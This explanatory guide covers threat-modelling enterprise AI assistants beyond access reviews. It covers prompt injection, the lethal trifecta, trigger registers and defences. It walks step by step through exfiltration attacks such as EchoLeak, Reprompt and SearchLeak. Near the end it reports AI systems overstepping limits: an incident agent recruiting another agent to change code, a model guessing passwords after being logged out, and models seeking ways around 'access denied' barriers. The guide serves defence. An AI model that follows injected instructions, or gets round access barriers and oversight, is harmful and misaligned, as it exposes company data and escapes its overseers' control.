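# Threat modelling enterprise AI assistants beyond the access review

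## What an access review checks and what it leaves out

An enterprise AI assistant uses a language model to read a company's data, and it may also act through tools, either for a user or on its own schedule. Connectors let the assistant read or change other systems, such as mail servers, file stores, ticket queues and code repositories. The permissions behind those connectors set the assistant's access scope, which is the data and actions open to it. Security teams usually approve an assistant by examining that scope, then add the assistant to the access review, the periodic check that each person or account still needs its permissions.

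Access reviews were developed for employees and ordinary software, whose behaviour a reviewer could roughly infer from the job title or the product. That inference is weaker for an assistant, because how it uses its permissions depends on the text it is reading and the model inside it, and either can change while the permissions stay the same.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks an assistant to find out why a supplier's delivery is late and to draft a reply.

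1. The employee's prompt goes to a controller, the ordinary program that surrounds the model. The controller joins the prompt to the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools.
2. The model receives all of this as its context and generates text. Here the text is a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox for the supplier's name.
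3. The controller runs the search through the mail connector, under some identity. With a delegated identity, the assistant acts with the employee's own permissions. With a service identity, it uses an account that belongs to the assistant and to no person.
4. The search returns several emails. The controller adds this retrieved content to the context and sends the whole to the model again.
5. The model may generate another tool call, perhaps to the ticket system, and the loop repeats until the model produces an output: an answer on the screen, a saved draft or, if the tools allow it, a sent message.

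*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise describes the controller in such systems as typically building the context from user prompts, history, tool calls and tool results.

The permission check happens at the third step, when the mail server establishes whether this identity may search this mailbox. The server has no information about which sentence in the context led the model to generate the search. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. Each time a system retrieves, transforms, stores or reuses context, it takes on assumptions about trust that may be undocumented.

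### Instructions and data in one stream

The supplier's emails and the employee's request deserve different degrees of trust, but the model gets no reliable marker of the difference. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the system turns trusted instructions, web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs into a single sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and the same layers of the network handle all of them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model only ever predicts the "next token".

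Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the assistant reads. The assistant then follows those instructions as if its user had given them. David C's example is a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. The candidate can do this without an account on the system. In the purchasing example, anyone who can get an email into the employee's mailbox can attack the assistant in the same way.

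Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers mark untrusted text with delimiters, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as useful practice but not a hard security boundary, since the model processes the markings as more text. The survey points to stronger designs under study, including typed regions of context and external policy engines that determine which content may authorise an action.

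It is an open question how far such work can go. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and he recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party can cause to misuse its privileges. Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer of the AI developer Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), he reports that models resist injection better as they grow more capable and that attack success rates keep falling, though not to zero. He gives no figures, and his company sells the models. The two positions are compatible, and under either one a security team has to assume that some injected instruction will eventually get through.

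An injected instruction can also be present in the context and have no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from a successful attack, in which the model follows the injected instruction instead of doing the user's task. A filter that flags suspicious wording in an email detects only presence, so other evidence is needed to determine whether the assistant followed the instruction.

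David C estimates the damage by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. This is a strong argument for narrow permissions, which an access review can check. But a list of permissions doesn't show which emails could trigger the attack or who would notice it.

### Threat modelling

These concerns fit within the wider practice of threat modelling, which the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Practitioners organise the work around four standard questions. The first two are "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" The third is what the team will do about the problems it has found, and the fourth is whether it did the job well. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the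 wording of each question.

A team can answer the first question with a diagram of the five steps above. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "working on" focuses the question on what is changing now rather than on the whole existing system. For an assistant, a new model version is such a change, even though it alters no permissions.

The best-known aid for the second question is STRIDE, a list of six threat categories from *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999): spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The memo, written for Microsoft's product teams, defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. Accidents matter for assistants, and Microsoft's guidance on AI systems asks teams to model them alongside attacks. For example, users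 may accept a wrong answer because the product makes the error hard to spot.

A team can answer the third question by mitigating a risk, eliminating it, transferring it or accepting it. According to Shostack, the fourth question began as a mechanical check that the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed the tickets, and it widened into a judgement of whether the work was effective and worth the effort.

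An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that traditional methods such as STRIDE assume deterministic software, in which the same input gives the same result, whereas a generative model's output varies from run to run. The objection applies to any method that traces a single expected path through the code. It applies less to the four questions, which assume nothing about the technology, but their answers need to cover a range of possible behaviour, including the rare and severe cases.

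### The ordinary access review

The access review covers a small part of the threat model well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out the underlying control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. An organisation reviews the privileges of chosen roles or classes of users at a frequency it sets, confirms that they are still needed, and reassigns or removes those that no longer fit. The control is part of the principle of least privilege, which allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access their assigned tasks require.

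Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes how access reviews work in Microsoft Entra ID, a widely used identity product. A designated reviewer goes through a list of users with access to a group or an application and marks each one "approve", "deny" or "don't know"; a user marked "don't know" keeps the access. The software can recommend denial on two grounds: the user has not signed in for 30 days, or the user's peers lack the same access. If several reviewers answer, the last response counts. Administrators can set up an automatic decision for cases where nobody answers. A denied user keeps access until the review period ends or an administrator stops the review.

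Both recommendation rules suit people better than assistants. An account that an assistant uses every night will never look inactive, regardless of what the assistant does with it.

Microsoft's *Create and manage downloadable access review history report* lists the fields in a review's history report as the resource, the principal under review (a user, a group or a service principal, which is an application's own identity), the result, the justification, the reviewer and the relevant dates. An assistant with a service identity can therefore have its own row. An assistant that works through delegated identities uses employees' permissions, and the rows covering those permissions list the employees' names. In both cases, the report has no field for what the principal did with its access, what prompted those actions, or which model was running.

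Security assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system meets its security claims. One of several definitions in NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* refers to grounds for justified confidence that a claim "has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore always concerns a particular claim. A completed access review gives good grounds for believing that a named person judged certain permissions still necessary on a certain date. It gives almost none for believing that the purchasing assistant will not follow an instruction in an email to forward a contract. Evidence for that second claim has to come from tests and observation, and Infosecurity Magazine's article argues that for AI systems such evidence can only be statistical, with wide uncertainty.

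### Anthropic's incident-response agent

A case from Anthropic's own operations shows how much can change while permissions stay the same. Clinton's team had connected Claude, the company's language model, to its process for responding to production incidents, which involves opening a channel, bringing in the right people and keeping records. The agent, meaning an assistant that carries out a series of steps on its own, had three tools. It could read production logs, which held no personal data, use the chat system Slack to open the incident channel and run the process, and draft a document for the review afterwards. It ran under a service identity.

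Anthropic assesses such agents with four questions of its own, about untrusted content, actions and identity, blast radius (the most damage that one compromise or error could do) and observability. The answers here were reassuring:

- The agent read only internal logs and internal Slack messages, so an injection would have required an insider or a compromised account.
- It could write new documents and Slack messages, but could not edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside endpoints.
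- The worst outcome the team could construct was a few mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that was already locked down.
- Every action reached the SIEM, the security information and event management system where a security team collects and searches its logs, so anything unexpected would surface within minutes.

The first of the four answers is the least secure because logs often record text that outsiders typed into a product, a possibility Clinton does not address.

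In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Immediately afterwards, during an incident, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace, the list of function calls that a program leaves when it fails. No human had arrived yet, so the agent used Slack to ask a second internal agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. It had never done this before. The second agent's fix went into a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval, and a human reviewed it before pushing it to production. Clinton's team later reconstructed the episode from logs and from the model's thinking traces, the intermediate text it generates before acting. In the traces, the model noted that it had completed its task and that no human was there, and then had the idea of fixing the problem.

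Access reviews in October and December 2025 would have listed the same account, resources and justification for the agent. A careful reviewer would have been right to approve it both times, because it still needed all its access. No attacker took part and no access control failed. The agent's entry would not have shown a route from Slack to the code base, because the permission to change code belonged to a different account.

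Clinton judges the outcome acceptable, largely for reasons of access. The request went through a Slack channel where people could watch and step in, and a human reviewer still had to approve the only action resembling a write to production. He concedes that the blast radius had grown, but says the new worst case was a code change containing a line from the production logs. Anthropic has since made such requests between agents a regular part of its incident response. He advises other security chiefs to limit access and actions without relying on what today's model seems unable to do.

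This is a vendor's account of a single episode in its own systems. It is fairly good evidence that a new model can behave in new ways under unchanged permissions, because Anthropic changed only the model, although the explanation rests on the company's own reading of the traces. It is weaker evidence that similar limits will hold elsewhere. Human review of the second agent's work contained the outcome, and nothing in the first agent's permissions guaranteed that review. At a company whose coding agent merges its own changes, the same Slack message could have altered production without anyone checking the change.

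Four more questions cover what the permission list missed in this episode and would miss in an attack. Several appear in some form in published frameworks, including Anthropic's.

1. What are the assistant's triggers, the events or content that can start, redirect or later release an action?
2. How much behavioural visibility do users and defenders have, meaning the ability to see what the assistant is doing while there is time to intervene?
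3. What is the audit coverage, the share of security-relevant events that leave a complete, retrievable and attributable record?
4. What persistence is there, meaning anything that continues to shape the assistant's behaviour, or keeps its access alive, after the session that created it?

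## Establishing what the assistant can reach and do

All four questions depend on an accurate account of the assistant's access, and a list of permissions is only part of that account. An adequate access review for an assistant also traces where data goes, whose identity each action uses, which actions each connector allows, and which outside destinations the assistant can contact. It ends by stating the blast radius.

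### The inventory and the data-flow diagram

The review starts with a list of every assistant and connector, including pilots. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, recommends recording each deployment's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

A list compiled from approval forms will be incomplete, because some employees connect assistants without asking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, therefore advises organisations to compare their registry periodically with the agents actually running and deny access to any that are missing from it. Approved connectors also need checking. Clinton explains that in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, an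 administrator first enables a connector for the organisation and each user then authorises their own account. The inventory should record both steps, since a connector that 3 people have authorised exposes much less than one that 3,000 have. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* treats it as a significant risk in itself if a security chief can't say with confidence what the company's agents can reach.

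The team then draws the data flows. For the purchasing assistant, the diagram shows the employee, the controller, the model and each connected system, with an arrow for every transfer and a boundary wherever data passes into someone else's control. Teams easily forget the arrow to the model provider, but OpenAI's guide notes that a controller on the company's own machine may still send prompts, retrieved content and tool results to a remotely hosted model. Each tool also needs an arrow back to the controller, because the tool's response can influence the next call.

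A completed record for the purchasing assistant might look like this:

| Connector | Identity | Allowed | Withheld | Route out of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Employee's, delegated | Search, read, save a draft | Send, delete, change forwarding rules | A draft, if the employee sends it |
| File store | Employee's, delegated | Search, read | Edit, share, delete | None |
| Ticket system | Assistant's own service account | Search, read | Comment, close, delete | None |
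| Carrier's tracking site | None (public page) | Look up a shipment number from the company's orders | Any other request | The shipment number |

### Delegated and service identities

With a delegated identity, the purchasing assistant can open only what the employee using it can open, so it can reach far more when that employee is a finance director.

A service identity has one set of permissions for all its users. If those permissions exceed a user's own, the user can use the assistant to get what the company would otherwise refuse them. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only when deploying it. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool in the workflow can use the agent to alter contracts and approve payments.

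Clinton arranges these identities on a spectrum, from a service account that does a single job to an employee at a keyboard, who is as responsible for the assistant's actions as for anything else done with those credentials. Accountability is less clear between the two, when an assistant uses a person's identity in systems that the person is not watching. For example, if the purchasing assistant runs overnight with an employee's permissions and saves a draft email that promises early payment, the mail server lists the employee as its author, even though the employee neither asked for the draft nor saw it.

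In its guide, OpenAI asks companies to give every agent an identity separate from any employee's, even when the agent works for one employee. Each access request should then establish who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits. Where a connector supports only the user's own sign-in, the inventory can at least record both the employee and the assistant.

The record should also state where the assistant's credentials are stored. According to Clinton, Anthropic's rule is that the environment where an agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, a proxy outside that environment adds the credentials to each connector call, so an attacker who takes over the session finds none to copy.

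### Actions, destinations and blast radius

Approving a mail connector as a whole is too broad, because searching a mailbox and sending from it carry very different risks. Reviewers therefore assess each action separately: read, search, draft, send, edit, share and delete. They apply the principle of least agency, which in Clinton's words means granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task". In Anthropic's business products, administrators can remove individual actions from a connector, so an assistant can draft documents but not send them.

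This precision is lost when the assistant has a general-purpose tool. Clinton warns that an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or command line, even without a tool labelled "delete". The verb list for such a tool has to include everything the browser or command line can do under the engineer's identity. Lists also go out of date, because an update may add a write action to a read-only connector. OpenAI's guide describes this risk and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them.

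Data can leave the assistant's environment (egress) without anyone sending a message. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) notes that a tool can pass information to an attacker by requesting a web page, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. The address of the page or image can contain the stolen data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could include images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to those sites.

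An egress allowlist permits traffic only to destinations the company has chosen. Clinton calls it the strongest control against prompt injection because an attacker who has taken over an assistant still has to get the data out. It works only if all traffic goes through a proxy that the assistant's environment can't reconfigure or bypass.

To state the blast radius, a team can use three measures from OpenAI's guide:

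- **Reachable surface** is the data, systems, actions and destinations open to the agent. For the purchasing assistant, it includes the mailbox, the files, the tickets and the carrier's site.
- **Effective blast radius** is the harm still possible once controls apply. Here the worst case might be a confidential contract term copied into a draft, which a hurried employee then sends to the wrong supplier.
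- **Maximum completed effect** is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. Here it is a misleading draft or answer, provided the listed routes are the only ones out.

OpenAI's guide cautions that approval can control whether a message is sent, but it doesn't undo the reading of sensitive data or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

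### Configured and effective access

The record so far describes configured access, but the assistant's effective access is often wider. Effective access is what it can retrieve and do in practice. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, shows employees only material they already have permission to view. This can be far more than anyone intended, because companies leave behind sites shared with all staff, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*).

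Many of these mistakes did little harm while the files were hard to find. An employee might have needed days to find a redundancy plan in a forgotten folder, but an assistant can retrieve it in answer to a question about next quarter's goals. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security products for agents, told John that designers of enterprise permissions relied on this difficulty to deter curious employees, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He did not quantify this, and his company has an interest in the claim, but the mechanism is plausible, and Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot deployment.

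A team can measure the gap by signing in as ordinary employees from several departments and asking the assistant about salaries, planned redundancies and passwords. Any answer the employee shouldn't have received points to a permission that needs correcting at the source. Until those permissions are corrected, administrators can use SharePoint's Restricted Content Discovery feature to hide whole sites from Copilot.

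Faults in the product can also widen effective access. Early in 2026, news outlets reported, and Microsoft confirmed, that Copilot had summarised emails labelled confidential. The affected companies had set data loss prevention (DLP) rules to stop Copilot processing labelled emails. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February in which it blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had first reported the fault on 21 January, and the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's notices gave a start time for the incident but did not disclose when the defect was introduced, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

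The known harm was small. Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. NHS England, whose IT support dashboard had carried a notice about the fault, said that drafts and sent emails remained accessible only to their authors and that the fault had exposed no patient data (relayed from the BBC by Shrivastava, 2026, in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). Microsoft also maintained that its data protection policies had "remained intact", but this is true only in that the rules stayed in place while Copilot failed to apply them.

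An access review during those weeks would have found nothing wrong, because the permissions were correct. A test could have revealed the fault if the tester had chosen the right folder. The fault appears to have affected only two folders, so a test with a labelled message in the inbox would probably have passed even while the fault was active. The Office 365 IT Pros article describes a suitable test. Its author sent a message labelled confidential about an invented project, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot mentioned that a reference existed but withheld the content, though by then Microsoft had repaired the system being tested.

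Labels can also create false confidence when the software works as designed. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) notes that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" while no DLP rule for Copilot refers to that label. He recommends recording Copilot's answer to a prompt before the rule exists and comparing it with the answer after enforcement. Even with the rule enforced, information can leak through citations, file titles and documents that users upload with a prompt. Unlabelled sensitive files need a different control. Microsoft plans one for Copilot Cowork, and Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the control's expected date.

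### Dangerous combinations

A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can approve a dangerous combination. Reading outside email, searching a contract folder and fetching a web page are each ordinary. An assistant that can do all three can receive an attacker's instruction, find a contract and send its contents to the attacker.

Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data. His examples include a GitHub connector that could read public issues (reports that anyone may file), access private code repositories, and create pull requests, through which private data could leave. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to tools. Willison worries that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different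 suppliers, who can each secure their own tool but don't control the combination.

TechTarget notes that security specialists disagree about which three properties belong in the trifecta, and some include an agent's speed or its ability to improve itself. Willison's version is the most useful for an access review because a team can check each property against the inventory and remove one.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

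- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check should validate its actions. In Meta's example, an attacker uses a spam message to instruct an email assistant to forward the inbox. The developer can stop this attack by admitting only mail from trusted senders, keeping private data out of the assistant's reach, or requiring a human to approve drafts to new recipients. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

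The rules differ mainly in their last property, where Meta's includes changes of state that send nothing outside. The purchasing assistant can be compared with a hypothetical support assistant that reads customers' tickets, looks up their account records and can change a delivery address, but can't send messages or contact websites.

| | Purchasing assistant | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Suppliers' emails | Customers' tickets |
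| Private data | Mailbox, contracts | Account records |
| External communication | Only a checked shipment number, or a draft the employee sends | None |
| Unsupervised change of state | None beyond saving a draft | Changes delivery addresses |
| Lethal trifecta | Two of three | Two of three |
| Rule of Two | A and B: within the limit | A, B and C: needs supervision |

Under Willison's test, both assistants lack a way to send data out of the company. Meta's rule does cover the support assistant, where an instruction hidden in one customer's ticket could redirect another customer's parcel without any data leaving the company. The company could require approval for each change. It could also have the controller restrict each session to the account of the customer who filed the ticket, which would greatly reduce the harm.

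The purchasing assistant's classification depends on two details that a permission list would omit. The controller has to check that each shipment number exists in the company's orders, or the model could put other text in the request. The employee's mail program also has to block outside images in drafts, or just opening a draft could send data out, much as in the Copilot Cowork flaw. If either safeguard is missing, the assistant has all three parts of the trifecta.

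### Whether access limits are enough

There is a strong argument for stopping at what the assistant can reach and do. Ordinary code enforces permissions and egress limits in the same way whatever text the model generates. For example, an assistant with no means of sending email can't send any, however persuasive an injected instruction is. The model itself resists an attack only with some probability. Willison dismisses filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

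*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tests a design in which the model only proposes actions, and code checks the user's permissions, the workspace and the format of the request before anything changes. In 25 trials in a business application shared by several organisations, covering seven kinds of failure, the system completed 23 tasks and executed nothing unsafe. With the safety layers selectively disabled, the same model completed only 17. The code-enforced checks stopped every violation aimed at them. They also helped the model finish its work, because it could use their specific error messages to correct its requests. The test was small and run by the system's own designers, but the result for the code-enforced checks follows from how they work and doesn't depend on the sample size.

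The latest results for models themselves look much better than 95%. Willison's notes for August 2026 describe a test that Anthropic commissioned of auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode approves actions without repeatedly asking the user. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. In another test, auto mode would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands and allowed the rest. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach.

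Access limits are justified, but permissions can't establish whether an action is the one the user meant. In Sohail and Haider's trials without the full design, two changes to the wrong record passed all the application's own checks because the user had permission to make the change and the request was correctly formed. Only a step that asks the user to choose between similar records, or to confirm the choice, could have caught the error. In a related example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

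Both examples require a human check, which is weaker than a check enforced in code. In the study behind the 89% figure, 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts in a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the result to support its automated alternative, and reviewers elsewhere may be more careful. Meta's rule still relies on human approval whenever an agent needs all three properties, although Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly.

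Egress limits can also fail when the code works correctly, because the code enforces whatever list an administrator has written. Willison describes two cases. Claude Cowork's default allowlist included Anthropic's own service, and researchers showed that an attacker with an account there could receive stolen files. Salesforce's list for its agent product still contained an expired domain, which researchers registered. Clinton's argument that an allowlist leaves nowhere for an attacker to receive data therefore holds only if attackers can't take over any listed destination or open an account there. The review should check each entry for both risks.

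Tighter limits would reduce these risks but also remove much of what makes an assistant useful. The Australian guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out the purchasing assistant, whose job is to compare outsiders' emails with private contracts. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outbound requests by fixed rules. Its security chief says the mode suits people at elevated risk and isn't meant for everyone, because it reduces functionality. Clinton warns that if a security team simply refuses to approve assistants, employees adopt ones it can't see. Most companies will therefore approve some assistants with broad access and accept the remaining risk.

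That risk can differ between two deployments with the same access. Suppose one copy of the purchasing assistant runs only when an employee asks about a delivery, and the employee reads each draft beside the supplier's email. A second copy has the same connectors, identities, verbs and destinations, but it processes all new mail overnight and leaves 60 drafts for approval in the morning. An attacker's email reaches the second copy without anyone invoking it, and the employee has less time to notice a strange sentence in each draft. Both copies have the same inventory entries and the same worst case, but the worst case is more likely with the second.

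## Triggers: what can make the assistant act

A trigger register records the difference between the two copies of the purchasing assistant. An employee's question starts the daytime copy, and a schedule starts the overnight one.

An attack may need two triggers together, such as a hostile email and an innocent question that leads the assistant to read it.

### Building the register

The team first uses the controller's configuration to list every event that starts a run: a user's prompt, a schedule, a new message, or a call from another program. It then follows the data-flow diagram and lists every kind of text that can enter the context during a run. Each arrow back to the controller gets an entry, even if it carries only error messages.

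For each entry, the team records the least trusted party who can write to it, who is often not the owner. Anyone who knows an employee's email address, for example, can write to that employee's mailbox. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) offers a scale for this column. Its audit method, designed for assistants built into operating systems, has seven classes of adversary, from A0, someone who only plants content for the assistant to read, through ordinary apps, outside services, other users of the device and administrators, to A6, malware on the device. A result for one class doesn't carry over to a stronger one, so an assistant that withstands a planted email may still fail against a malicious app.

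The team also notes whether a person is present when the action happens. Someone who approves 60 drafts the next morning doesn't count as present. The team then records the most serious action the trigger can lead to, taken from the connector record. The last column lists the control that stops that action, and the team should mark whether ordinary code enforces it or it depends on how the model behaves.

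A register for the purchasing assistant might look like this:

| Trigger | Who can write to it | Person present | Most serious action | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's prompt | The employee | Yes | A saved draft | Connector permissions (code) |
| Link that pre-fills a prompt | Anyone who can get the employee to click | Yes, but someone else wrote the prompt | A search of mail and files, then a draft | The page waits for the employee to press Enter (code) |
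| Email or calendar invitation | Anyone with the employee's address | Daytime copy only | A contract term copied into a draft | The model's resistance; the employee's reading of the draft |
| Shared file | Anyone with editing rights, including guests | Daytime copy only | As for email | As for email, plus editing rights (code) |
| Ticket | Staff, and other agents that post comments | Daytime copy only | As for email | As for email |
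| Carrier's tracking page | The carrier, or whoever takes over its site | Daytime copy only | A false delivery date in a draft | The controller passes on only the status and date (code) |
| Nightly timetable | An administrator | No | Dozens of drafts | A cap on drafts per run (code) |
| Error or refusal from a connected system | That system's owner | Daytime copy only | A search for another route | Connector permissions (code) |
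| Delayed condition | Whoever planted the text | Yes, but busy with something else | Any action open in that session | The controller clears retrieved text after each task (code) |

A team can easily make the mistake of listing only the events that start a run, which leaves out every route an outsider would use. It may also write "injection filter" in the last column without recording when anyone last tested the filter.

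The team can test the rows for email, files and tickets simply. A tester sends a message from an outside account that asks for a nonsense word in the reply, then asks the assistant an ordinary question on the same subject. If the assistant uses the word as instructed, and doesn't merely quote it, the trigger works. The team should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Labs built the attack.

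1. The attacker sends an employee an email from outside the company. It contains instructions that appear to address the employee and never mention an AI.
2. Microsoft's classifier, which should catch injected instructions before they reach the model, lets the email through because of that wording.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email alongside internal documents. The researchers had made the email long and spread it over common office subjects, so it matched many questions.
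4. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes outside addresses from its answers, but the filter doesn't recognise an alternative way of writing them.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A browser policy permits images only from listed sites, but one of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. The request delivers the data to the attacker's server.

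The instructions also stopped Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee had no obvious reason to suspect it.

The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the findings came out on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity score as 9.3 and reports that customers did not need to take any action and that no evidence of malicious use had emerged. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack path existed, but not of how often criminals use such paths.

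EchoLeak is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent, but the attack still depends on the employee asking Copilot a question. It therefore involves two rows in the register, the employee's prompt and the incoming email. A team that had recorded only the prompt would have seen only an authorised user's request.

Ravia knows of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack. His company sells protection against such attacks, but the steps of the attack support his claim, since all the controls that failed were Microsoft's. He presents EchoLeak as a new class of attack called a "scope violation", in which text from a less privileged source leads the model to handle more privileged data. Willison (2025) considers it an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. The disagreement matters little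 to a defender, because both identify the same weakness, which is that the email and the internal documents were in one context and data could be sent out from it.

### Links that pre-fill a prompt

Many AI products accept a prompt inside a web address, so a link can open the assistant with a question already filled in. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a link to Microsoft's own site that did this in Copilot Personal, the consumer product. When a user clicked the link, Copilot immediately ran the attacker's prompt, without using any connectors or plugins.

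Copilot's safeguard against sending personal data to outside sites covered only the first web request. The researchers had Copilot make each request twice, and the second got through. The attacker's server then replied with further instructions based on what Copilot had already disclosed. Inspecting the original prompt would not have shown what data the attacker wanted, and the theft continued even if the user closed the chat.

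Unlike EchoLeak, a link like this puts the attacker's text in the place reserved for the user's own request. Defences that mark retrieved content as untrusted don't apply, because nothing has been retrieved, and the session record will probably show the user as the source of the prompt.

Microsoft fixed Reprompt, which had not affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, but in June 2026 the same kind of link worked on the enterprise product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the search page in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise treated text in a link as instructions, so a link could direct Copilot to search the victim's mail, calendar and files. Copilot then put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard neutralised such images only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still appearing. Bing was on the list of permitted image sites,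 and its image search fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft rated this flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has patched it.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so mail filters were unlikely to block it. Varonis recommends monitoring for Copilot search links with encoded instructions. A security team can also test each assistant it uses by opening a link that contains a harmless question. If the assistant answers before anyone presses Enter, the register needs a row for links.

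### Schedules, errors and other agents

When an assistant runs on a schedule, no person starts it, but the company still controls when it runs. If incoming mail starts the assistant, the sender controls when it runs, and can choose a quiet hour and send as many messages as the mail system accepts. Products are moving towards runs that no user starts. In late September 2026, OpenAI added a section on "dots", which it describes as always-on agents, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

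System events can redirect an assistant without any attacker. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation. It tried to log back in by guessing common passwords, then found another access path that someone had left open. OpenAI has measured a milder form of this behaviour by placing models in workplace tasks just after a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The tests mostly involved low stakes and left out the deployed product's safeguards. Even so, a refusal from a connected system belongs in the register, because the assistant may respond with an action nobody asked for.

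Messages from other agents are harder to list because they can arrive through channels built for people. In Anthropic's incident-response case, the Slack message that led the second agent to write code was one of its triggers. Anyone who could post in the channel could presumably have sent a similar message. The purchasing assistant is exposed in the same way wherever another agent comments on tickets.

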